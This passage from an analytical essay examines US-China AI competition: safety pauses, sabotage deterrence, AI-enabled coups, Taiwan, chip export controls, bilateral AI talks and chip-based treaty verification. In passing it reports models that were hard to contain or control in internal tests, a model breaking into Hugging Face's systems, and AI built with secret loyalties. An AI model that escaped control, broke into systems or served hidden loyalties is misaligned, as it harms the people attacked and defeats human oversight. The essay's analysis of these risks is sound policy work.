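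Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that in November many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and some feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

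Keeping a model from the public isn't enough to make it safe, as Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills. An unreleased model can still break into other companies' systems, as happened at Hugging Face, or help build a more dangerous successor. A company uses its lead for safety only if it slows development or moves people and chips to safety work. OpenAI did both in August, but shelving a model in September did not necessarily slow the development of the next one.

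### American rivals

OpenAI's closest rival in November 2026 was Anthropic. If OpenAI had stopped for six months, Anthropic would probably have overtaken it long before any Chinese company did. A company with a domestic rival this close can't use the US lead over China to pause on its own.

OpenAI had allowed for this pressure in its safety rules. A clause it added in April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The clause applies to American rivals as well as Chinese ones.

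Competition also splits American computing power among companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In the project's scenario, China pools 10 percent of the world's total in a single national effort, which would match or exceed OpenAI's share even though the US as a whole would have far more.

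Amodei's answer is to regulate all the American companies together. He told Schneider that Western companies can "all be brought under the same law", whereas no authority governs both the US and China. This is the main reason to think fewer countries at the frontier would make coordination easier. If every leading developer is American, Congress can make them all slow down at once, and none would fall behind the others by obeying.

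In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed rules modeled on aviation safety. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research, and the government could block models that failed. Opponents of such laws often argue that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down. Amodei accepts this argument, so he wants a US lead large enough to weaken it.

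But the US has had a lead all along and has not used it this way. In September 2026, OpenAI was still asking Congress for mandatory safety requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*), and that month's White House accord sets no limit on speed. Although a lead may make regulation easier to defend, it can also make it seem less urgent.

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief reports that critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. That criticism is fair for the industry as a whole, but a single company that stopped would mostly lose its place to the others. The request for an international effort suggests that many of the signers did not think an American lead and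 American laws would be enough.

### How long must a lead be?

China was about six months behind the US on Epoch AI's index in August 2026. Amodei proposed spending a quarter of a two-year lead on safety, but a quarter of a six-month lead is only about six weeks. Aschenbrenner's six-month stop would use up the whole lead. OpenAI's two-week pause would have used about 8 percent of it if it had delayed all American progress by two weeks.

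Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that with tighter chip controls and less distillation, the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would be long enough for a six-month stop, but neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner based his six-month figure on an estimate of how long the safety work would take. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that year that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that when OpenAI put its largest run on hold in August, it did not say when it would resume.

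The value of a longer lead depends on how long the essential safety work takes, which is unknown. Extending the lead from six months to two years makes the difference only if the work takes between six months and two years. If it takes two months, the shorter lead is already enough, and if it takes ten years, even the longer lead is far too short.

The same reasoning applies if the leader has to stop and check each new generation of models. Suppose a generation takes six months to develop, and careful checks add three months that a rival skips. A six-month lead then pays for two careful generations before the rival draws level:

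6 months of lead ÷ 3 months of checks per generation = 2 generations

A two-year lead would pay for eight.

Suppose AI makes research three times as fast for any developer that reaches a certain level, so that a generation takes two months. If the checks still take three months, the six-month lead is long enough for two careful generations, but the rival catches up after 10 months instead of 18, so safety researchers would have little more than half the time to understand the same amount of change. If AI speeds up the checks just as much, they take one month each and the lead is long enough for six careful generations.

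Faster research could also widen the gap. The leader would reach the faster pace six months before its rival, and could make 18 months of ordinary progress in that time. This is why Amodei thinks a temporary lead could become a lasting one. The leader could then give up some of its extra progress for safety and still be ahead. But if China stole the leader's model, it could start from the same point and skip the safety work. Aschenbrenner thought American companies' security was too weak to prevent such a theft.

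Lehane wrote in September 2026 that AI was not yet improving itself without human direction, but that AI agents could already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. OpenAI wants to use automated researchers for alignment as well as for building stronger models. These researchers would make a short lead more useful if they turn out to be as good at alignment as at building stronger models, but less useful if they mostly do the latter.

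A leader also needs a reason to pause, and evidence of danger may come late. Amodei told Schneider that two competing superpowers would pause only if they had truly compelling evidence of danger, which he didn't think existed in early 2025. A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of a later Amodei essay, pointed out that in *AI 2027* the earlier models are mostly aligned, so there is no such evidence until more advanced models exist. The leader would then have to use up its lead near the end of the race, when each month of delay gives up the most progress.

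### Bargaining from strength

Aschenbrenner doubts that the US and China could keep an agreement to slow down if they were close in AI capability, because either could secretly start racing again and win within months. He compares this with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s, the US and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If both had cut their arsenals to almost nothing, a small secret program could have been decisive. A large US lead would offer similar protection, because a Chinese program that broke the agreement would have to make up a two-year gap.

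He would therefore wait until it was clear that the US would win and then offer China a deal. The US would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Anthropic also thinks that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the US is far ahead. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and the benefits of AI, so that other countries have a reason to accept its standards and join.

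China would have to believe that the US would keep its promise after it no longer needed China's cooperation. If superintelligence gives its owner the complete military dominance that Aschenbrenner expects, nothing would stop the US from breaking that promise. Chinese leaders who foresaw this might prefer sabotage or an all-out effort to catch up over cooperating.

Aschenbrenner cites nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent, but its history is mixed, because American dominance did not lead the Soviet Union to accept limits. In 1946, when only the US had the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries agreed on the nonproliferation treaty in 1968, when both had large arsenals, and the treaty mainly restricted countries that had no nuclear weapons.

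### Delaying dangerous open models

Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. If these models stay far behind American ones, criminals and hostile states get dangerous capabilities later. Defenders can use the delay to strengthen their systems with the American models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called this period the "defenders window", according to Lehane.

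Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows how a US lead can reduce the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners in April 2026. That month, Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs than they had in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Three months later, Kimi K3, the strongest open Chinese model, was still far behind the leading US models at hacking.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and has an interest in stricter controls on them, also argues that they take fewer precautions. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In its own tests, CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for US models.

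The delay helps more against some dangers than others. Software companies can fix bugs before attackers find them, but protecting people from a new disease takes much longer. Amodei notes that severe biological risks may be harder to manage than hacking because attackers have a strong advantage in biology. A delay could therefore prevent many hacking attacks but only postpone a biological one.

How the US gets its lead also matters. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous capability in January 2028, and an open Chinese model with the same capability, which criminals could use, would follow in July. If the American companies speed up by six months, the lead doubles to a year and defenders have longer to prepare, but criminals still get the capability in July 2028, or sooner if Chinese developers learn from the American models. The American companies also have less time to learn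 how to control the capability before they reach it. If chip controls instead slow China by six months, defenders get the same year to prepare, and criminals don't get the capability until January 2029.

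## Why might a large US lead make catastrophe more likely?

A large US lead could make catastrophe more likely if Chinese leaders decided they were about to lose for good. They might then sabotage American AI projects, go to war, or rush out dangerous systems of their own. The danger of war depends on Chinese leaders believing that AI could make the US militarily unbeatable, and American analysts mostly think they don't believe this yet. A lead could also let a few Americans seize power at home.

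### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known version of the argument about sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restated it and answered critics. It has five steps:

1. A country with the only superintelligent AI could invent weapons much faster than its rivals, and might find a way to protect itself from their nuclear missiles.
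2. Rivals could not rely on its promise to leave them alone. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human help. This would probably take months or years, so rivals would have time to act.
4. AI projects are easy to damage. Large data centers are hard to put underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply of chips is easy to disrupt.
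5. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed to threaten their survival. They could start by secretly spoiling training runs and go on to destroy data centers. A country that expected this would have less reason to seek dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The comparison is loose, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while a country that sabotages an AI project strikes first. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want countries to state what they would respond to, escalate gradually and let each other verify what their AI projects are doing.

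### Would the threats work?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr doubts that the threats are credible. He writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike, because progress has no obvious threshold and intelligence about it is unreliable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection. Mazarr and two colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that a misreading could start a war.

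They also pointed out that a country loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop the project. The country would have to spend money on protection, and it might avoid an intelligence recursion if it knew that rivals were most likely to attack one. But rivals would have to detect the recursion, which is hard to do from outside a data center.

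The two sides disagree most directly about protecting data centers. Mazarr wants the US to disperse and defend them, so that nobody could gain much from a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think that too much protection could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Protection makes a panicked attack less tempting but also makes it harder for a rival to stop a project that really is dangerous.

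Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence unstable, whether or not countries adopted their plan. They make this point to defend their plan, but it also supports the view that a rapidly growing US lead would be dangerous.

### How likely is an attack?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that China or the US would start a war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the other side's program, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

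Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that China might be unsure about three things: whether AI can give a country a decisive advantage, whether the US will get it, and whether the US would use it to threaten China's survival. Suppose Chinese leaders think each is 50 percent likely if the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent

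If sabotage were certain to stop the American project but carried a 10 percent risk of a war as disastrous for China as the US misusing its advantage, China's leaders would have reason to try it. If the US convinced them that it was only 20 percent likely to misuse its advantage, the total risk from waiting would fall to 5 percent, and they would do better to wait.

Such assurances are hard to make convincing. A later president could have different intentions, and a penalty that seems large today might not restrain a country that had become far more powerful than any other. Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical when a rival is uncertain, or expects to catch up eventually, because the US then has to reassure it less.

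The US could also be the attacker. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, concludes that war is unlikely. But it finds that a country is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most mental tasks) than to stop a rival from gaining one. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the US might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

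### The trap in the case for racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the beliefs, held by people who want the US to race, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If they are right, China has as strong a reason to stop an American project as the US has to build one.

The US could avoid a serious risk of war, they argue, only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the US project had got, or thought it could win the race itself. If China didn't understand the stakes, the US would have little reason to race. Hiding the project would be very hard because of the electricity, chips and people it needs. And China would think it could win only if the race was so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use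 a two-year lead for a safety pause, because a longer lead leaves China less hope of winning without force.

Spying doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal American models, the US loses its lead, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that anyone who expects a lead to be decisive should worry more about losing control of AI. A lead is most likely to become decisive if AI improves too fast for rivals to catch up, and such rapid progress would leave little time to work out how to control it.

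A government might race to build superintelligence even if it could lose control of it. Suppose the US thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if China would hold back as long as the US did, the US would prefer to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to race only if the other does. In the table, the first number is the value of the outcome to the US and the second is its value to China.

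| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The table in their paper has the 0 and the 2 the other way round, but this version matches their description. If q is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 10q to the US and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. The US should hold back if

10q > 1 + q, which means q > 1/9

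With these invented numbers, 11 percent confidence in China would be enough.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a less hopeful game, a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Which game fits depends largely on how dangerous governments think winning would be. Governments that expect the winner to keep control of its AI may prefer winning alone to joint restraint, but trust and verification may be enough to hold both sides back if they expect the winner to lose control.

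Other analysts reject the belief behind both the race and the trap, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there would be no single moment when China faced defeat. CNAS argues that a country would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and might not always succeed. If they are right, China has less reason to attack, but a large lead is also less useful to the US, including as a bargaining tool.

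### Who would control the winning AI?

Even dictators need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this check by doing the work itself. They think heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, even in an established democracy.

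They describe three ways it could happen. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal only to that leader. Someone could secretly build a loyalty into AI that others believe is neutral. Or a few people could keep the best AI for weapons, hacking and planning to themselves and use it to gain power until they could take over.

This danger comes more from one company or agency getting far ahead of everyone else in the US than from a US lead over China. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had models near the frontier, which made it harder for any of them to have the best AI to itself. Concentrating American computing power in one company to beat China, as the government does in the safer ending of *AI 2027*, would weaken that protection.

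A stronger China would not offer much protection either, because it could do little to stop a coup in Washington. Stronger AI would also give China's leaders the same means of controlling their own population. Davidson and colleagues suggest checking AI for secret loyalties, giving several groups access to the best systems, and having governments buy AI from more than one supplier. These remedies are more direct, and none requires a smaller US lead. A large lead matters more after a coup, because whoever took over the US might then dominate other countries too.

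### Does trying to win make the race worse?

Rendall and colleagues, who report that President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", worry about a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race driven by the hope of a lasting first-mover advantage would itself be a serious risk to US security. Patell and Guest note that rivals might develop AI more recklessly to keep up if they feared the US.

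The formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, which divides the lead by the rival's enmity, shows how an attempt to widen the lead could backfire. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.6. If new controls raise the lead to 0.36 but also raise China's enmity to 0.75, the safety level falls:

0.36 ÷ 0.75 = 0.48

Nobody has measured how much chip controls change enmity, so the example shows only that a bigger lead doesn't guarantee more caution.

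China does not yet seem to be in an all-out race. Rendall and colleagues say it does not appear bent on reaching superintelligence first. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but, unlike in Silicon Valley, is not the main goal of AI developers. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. American talk of a winner-takes-all race could therefore help push China into one.

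But Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to compete, which US restraint wouldn't remove. Moonshot wanted more Blackwell chips to build a better product, whatever Beijing thought about superintelligence. The security dilemma would matter more if the Chinese government took control of AI development and put far more money into it.

### How Beijing reads the controls

According to *Silicon Hegemon* (Erickson, 2023), Beijing assumes that the October 2022 controls were designed to hamper China's technological progress. The controls also block civilian buyers, so outsiders can't easily rule out that aim.

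Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers treated a private company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials think the same way today, they might see a large OpenAI lead as a military threat even if the Pentagon had no part in it.

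Selling chips doesn't necessarily reassure Beijing. Lutnick's "addicted" remark made the H20 sales look like another way to keep China dependent. These accounts of Chinese thinking rely mainly on American analysts and Beijing's behavior, so they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately expect.

### Large leads, small leads and parity

A rival has the strongest reason to attack when its opponent's lead is large, still growing and not yet decisive. If China is only a few months behind, it has less reason to go to war because it can hope to catch up, but both sides have more reason to cut corners on safety. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether a country could gain a decisive advantage at all, and note that the US and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could quickly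 turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If Chinese leaders expected that, even a six-month US lead could alarm them.

Parity could also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that because governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, two evenly matched countries might each think they were ahead and expect to win a war. But parity could also make cooperation more attractive. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that China's progress made collaboration the rational choice for the US. The US gives up less by agreeing to limits if it has little chance of getting far ahead. However, either side could still cheat and win within months, as Aschenbrenner objects.

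### Taiwan

Virtually all the chips used to train and run the leading AI models come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. According to the "silicon shield" theory, this helps protect the island, because a war would interrupt China's own chip supply. China gets about a third of its semiconductors from Taiwan, Asia Times reports.

Some analysts think US export controls weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield", the protection Taiwan gets from China's reliance on its chips. Lawfare suggests that if China can't buy the most advanced Taiwanese chips anyway, it loses less by starting a war. A large US lead could make war more tempting, because American companies depend on Taiwan's factories much more than Huawei does, and destroying those factories would slow the US more than China. The Council on Foreign Relations also describes the argument that a chip shortage might give Beijing a reason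 to seize the factories.

Others argue that controls instead make war less attractive. Another Council on Foreign Relations article explains that Taiwan's factories need machines, parts and maintenance from the US and its allies, which Washington could cut off after an invasion. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a more restrained US foreign policy, calls captured factories a "hollow prize". An article in War on the Rocks argues that an invasion would be more tempting if TSMC could make advanced chips using only Taiwanese supplies.

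Restrictions on manufacturing equipment could also keep China dependent on imported chips for longer, so it would have more to lose from a war. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger discusses this as a possible strategy but warns of considerable costs.

The two arguments are partly about different controls. Restricting finished chips reduces what China would lose in a war, while restricting equipment makes China more dependent on imports and would make captured factories less useful. Both arguments therefore suggest that war would be less attractive to China if the US sold it more chips but kept the equipment controls. But Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons that have little to do with chips, and Defense Priorities considers both the shield and the temptation to seize the factories to be weak. The licensed H200 sales were also too small to make China noticeably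 more dependent on Taiwan.

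## Did the chip decisions change how the two governments dealt with AI risk?

The US and China began formal talks on AI risk in 2026, but there is little sign that chip sales led to them. American officials said they kept chip controls out of the talks, and the two presidents agreed on a limit to military AI three days after the US tightened those controls. Chips were part of trade bargaining, most clearly in July 2025, when Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets.

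### Chips in the trade talks

China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. On October 9, 2025, it announced broad new export controls on them. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later, and China agreed to suspend the controls. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the US agreed in the same deal to suspend for a year its "affiliates" rule, a BIS rule that had extended blacklisting to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. China also promised to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies, presumably including the one into Nvidia.

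The US traded an export control for rare earths, but the official summary of the deal doesn't mention AI chips. Trump announced the H200 sales less than six weeks later and said he had informed Xi, who had "responded positively". Reuters notes that the decision also followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang describes the H200 decision and the suspension of rare-earth controls as steps by each side to reduce tension. They could have been part of an unwritten bargain, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Beijing blocked the H200 in January 2026, which would be odd if it had just suspended its rare-earth controls to get the chip.

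| Trump–Xi meeting | Announced outcome | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, October 2025 | China suspends rare-earth controls, the US suspends the affiliates rule and cuts tariffs | Absent from the official US summary |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New boards for trade and investment, and Chinese promises on rare earths, aircraft and farm goods | Trump said he discussed the H200 |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and a longer trade truce | Xi wanted looser controls, but the US kept them out of the preparatory talks |
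| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must take part in major military decisions that use AI | The H200 remained the best chip China could buy |

Accounts of the Beijing meeting differ. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions neither AI nor chips. Hunnicutt (2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as saying, "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting." Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had discussed both AI guardrails and the H200, according to The Next Web. Greer also said that China would decide whether its companies bought the H200, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). Both men could therefore be right if the presidents talked about Beijing's import limits but not American export rules.

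The US government had cleared about ten Chinese buyers shortly before the meeting, and Huang boarded Trump's plane during a stop in Alaska. Some observers saw his presence as a subtle signal to Beijing, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The first sizable H200 deliveries came only in the summer, so if the US was offering the chip as a gesture, China was slow to accept it.

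### What the talks on AI risk produced

The Biden administration held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, when chip controls were tight. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official summary of the 2025 trade deal includes nothing comparable, although Washington had reopened H20 sales by then.

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry later described the meeting as the first AI dialogue. Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

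Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington that week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI dialogue, with its next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to complete a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network and Beijing mistook it for a government attack. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it's unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose. A government might also hesitate to report an accident that revealed a secret capability.

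Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed AI should not take "major military actions" on its own. This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, compliance is hard to check because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

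### Did anyone link the talks to chip sales?

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Xi also told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" on AI, which CNN interpreted as a reference to American containment (quoted in Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026).

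The US refused to reopen the subject of chip controls. Greer said that the New York talks excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel.

The November summit is better evidence that the two governments could deal with AI risk separately from chip controls. Trump and Xi met on November 19, three days after BIS announced its limits on remote access. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said in the interview that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license.

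Talks took place both when Washington was loosening its chip controls and when it was tightening them, so chip sales were evidently not a requirement for them. Still, the clearances in May could have improved the mood in Beijing, and China might have offered more in September if the US had been willing to negotiate over Blackwell chips.

Fear of hacking is a more likely reason for the talks. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported that American officials intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. In September, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, also warned that Claude and GPT could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons, ABC News reports. The US had much stronger hacking models, so China had a reason to want warnings from Washington whatever happened to the H200.

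However, the AI talks weren't completely separate from trade. The same officials handled both subjects, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the AI discussions as part of the economic consultations. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI dialogue could stop too.

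### How officials talk about the race

Trump continued to describe AI as a race while his officials negotiated with China. In September, he told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). In November, Reuters reported a softer position from Trump, who said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the US far behind China.

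Taken literally, that condition leaves room for strict rules. The US was about six months ahead on Epoch AI's index in August. If China kept its pace, a testing requirement that delayed every American model by three months would still leave the US three months ahead, and a six-month delay would leave the two countries level. The condition is much more restrictive for someone who believes the lead is only a few weeks, as some leaderboards suggested, or who expects a short delay to decide the race.

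US officials have cited the race with China to support both looser and tighter chip controls. David Sacks defended the H20 sales as a way to take business from Huawei, while Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models and welcomed the new limits on remote access. The race seems to have discouraged domestic rules more than it has discouraged narrow agreements with Beijing, because a limit that binds both countries doesn't put either one behind.

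Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again, which weakened the usual argument that a company can't risk slowing down.

### How people used Kimi K3

Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, became part of several existing arguments. That week, Chow reported that Washington faced three questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US, and how to get more of the world to use American AI.

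People who wanted tighter controls could cite Moonshot's reported use of banned and rented Blackwell chips as a sign that companies could get around the existing controls. BIS later closed much of the rental route, but K3 was not the only reason, since the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed had added to the pressure by then.

K3 also made it easier to argue for light regulation, since a closer rival makes any delay look more damaging. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argued against restrictions for a different reason, telling the Security Council that when OpenAI's models attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models kept his team from using them for defense. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

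To supporters of an agreement, a strong Chinese model means the US gives up less by accepting joint limits, as Goldstein and Salib argued about DeepSeek in 2025. But the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI risk in May, before K3 was announced, so K3 did not prompt them. Chow reports that less than a week before the announcement, former American officials were defending the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

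### Proposals from London and Beijing

On November 30, 2026, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the US and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July with 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan. Beijing presents it as a way for developing countries to share in AI instead of depending on a few American companies. The group's appeal rests largely on open models, which Chinese companies supply cheaply. At the Security Council, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". A global agreement that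 relied on American chip controls would face the same objection.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments.

### How chips could help verify an agreement

Governments could track advanced chips under a treaty to check whether a country was secretly training a powerful model. The chips are physical objects that few factories can make, so they are easier to track than the work of a company's researchers, which outsiders can't see.

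Inspectors would start by counting. They could compare the sales records of TSMC and Nvidia with the number of chips each country declared, and investigate any that were missing. Smuggling makes this hard in China. Epoch AI's estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and the difference between those figures is enough for more than 100 clusters of 10,000 H200s:

(1,600,000 − 290,000) ÷ 10,000 = 131

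Each cluster could perform 10^26 training operations in about ten months. Licensed sales are easier to count than smuggled ones because BIS knows the seller, the buyer and the approved quantity. The record improves if licensed chips replace smuggled ones, but if they add to them, inspectors have more chips to monitor. Even with a license, some facts remain unclear, such as who owns the 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong.

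The next check is whether the chips are where their owner says they are. A chip could send a signed reply to a trusted server, which would measure the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds for the round trip comes from no farther away than

200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t kilometers

If a chip replied to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it would have to be within 1,000 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. Timing replies could not reliably distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, which border each other. A treaty using this method would also need Beijing's consent. After the dispute over alleged back doors in the H20, both countries would have to be able to inspect the system.

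Governments could also license large data centers and inspect the models trained there. A site with 100,000 H200s would be hard to hide because its servers would draw about 128 megawatts, not counting cooling. But a treaty that covered only giant sites would have missed K3, which probably needed only 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips. At roughly 2 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server, those chips would draw 4 to 6 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centers. Better training methods will keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

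BIS's new remote-access rule sets a much lower threshold, equal to about 300 B200s, and counts linked data centers together. A treaty would need similar definitions.

Chip sales could also support an agreement, because a buyer that relies on American chips has something to lose by cheating. But the US gains leverage only if it attaches conditions to the sales. The January 2026 rule restricted military use and remote access, but it did not require Chinese buyers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or report accidents. Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 also suggests that a threat to cut off supply would not have been very persuasive. Blackwell chips and chipmaking equipment might give the US more leverage, since China was still asking for looser controls in September.

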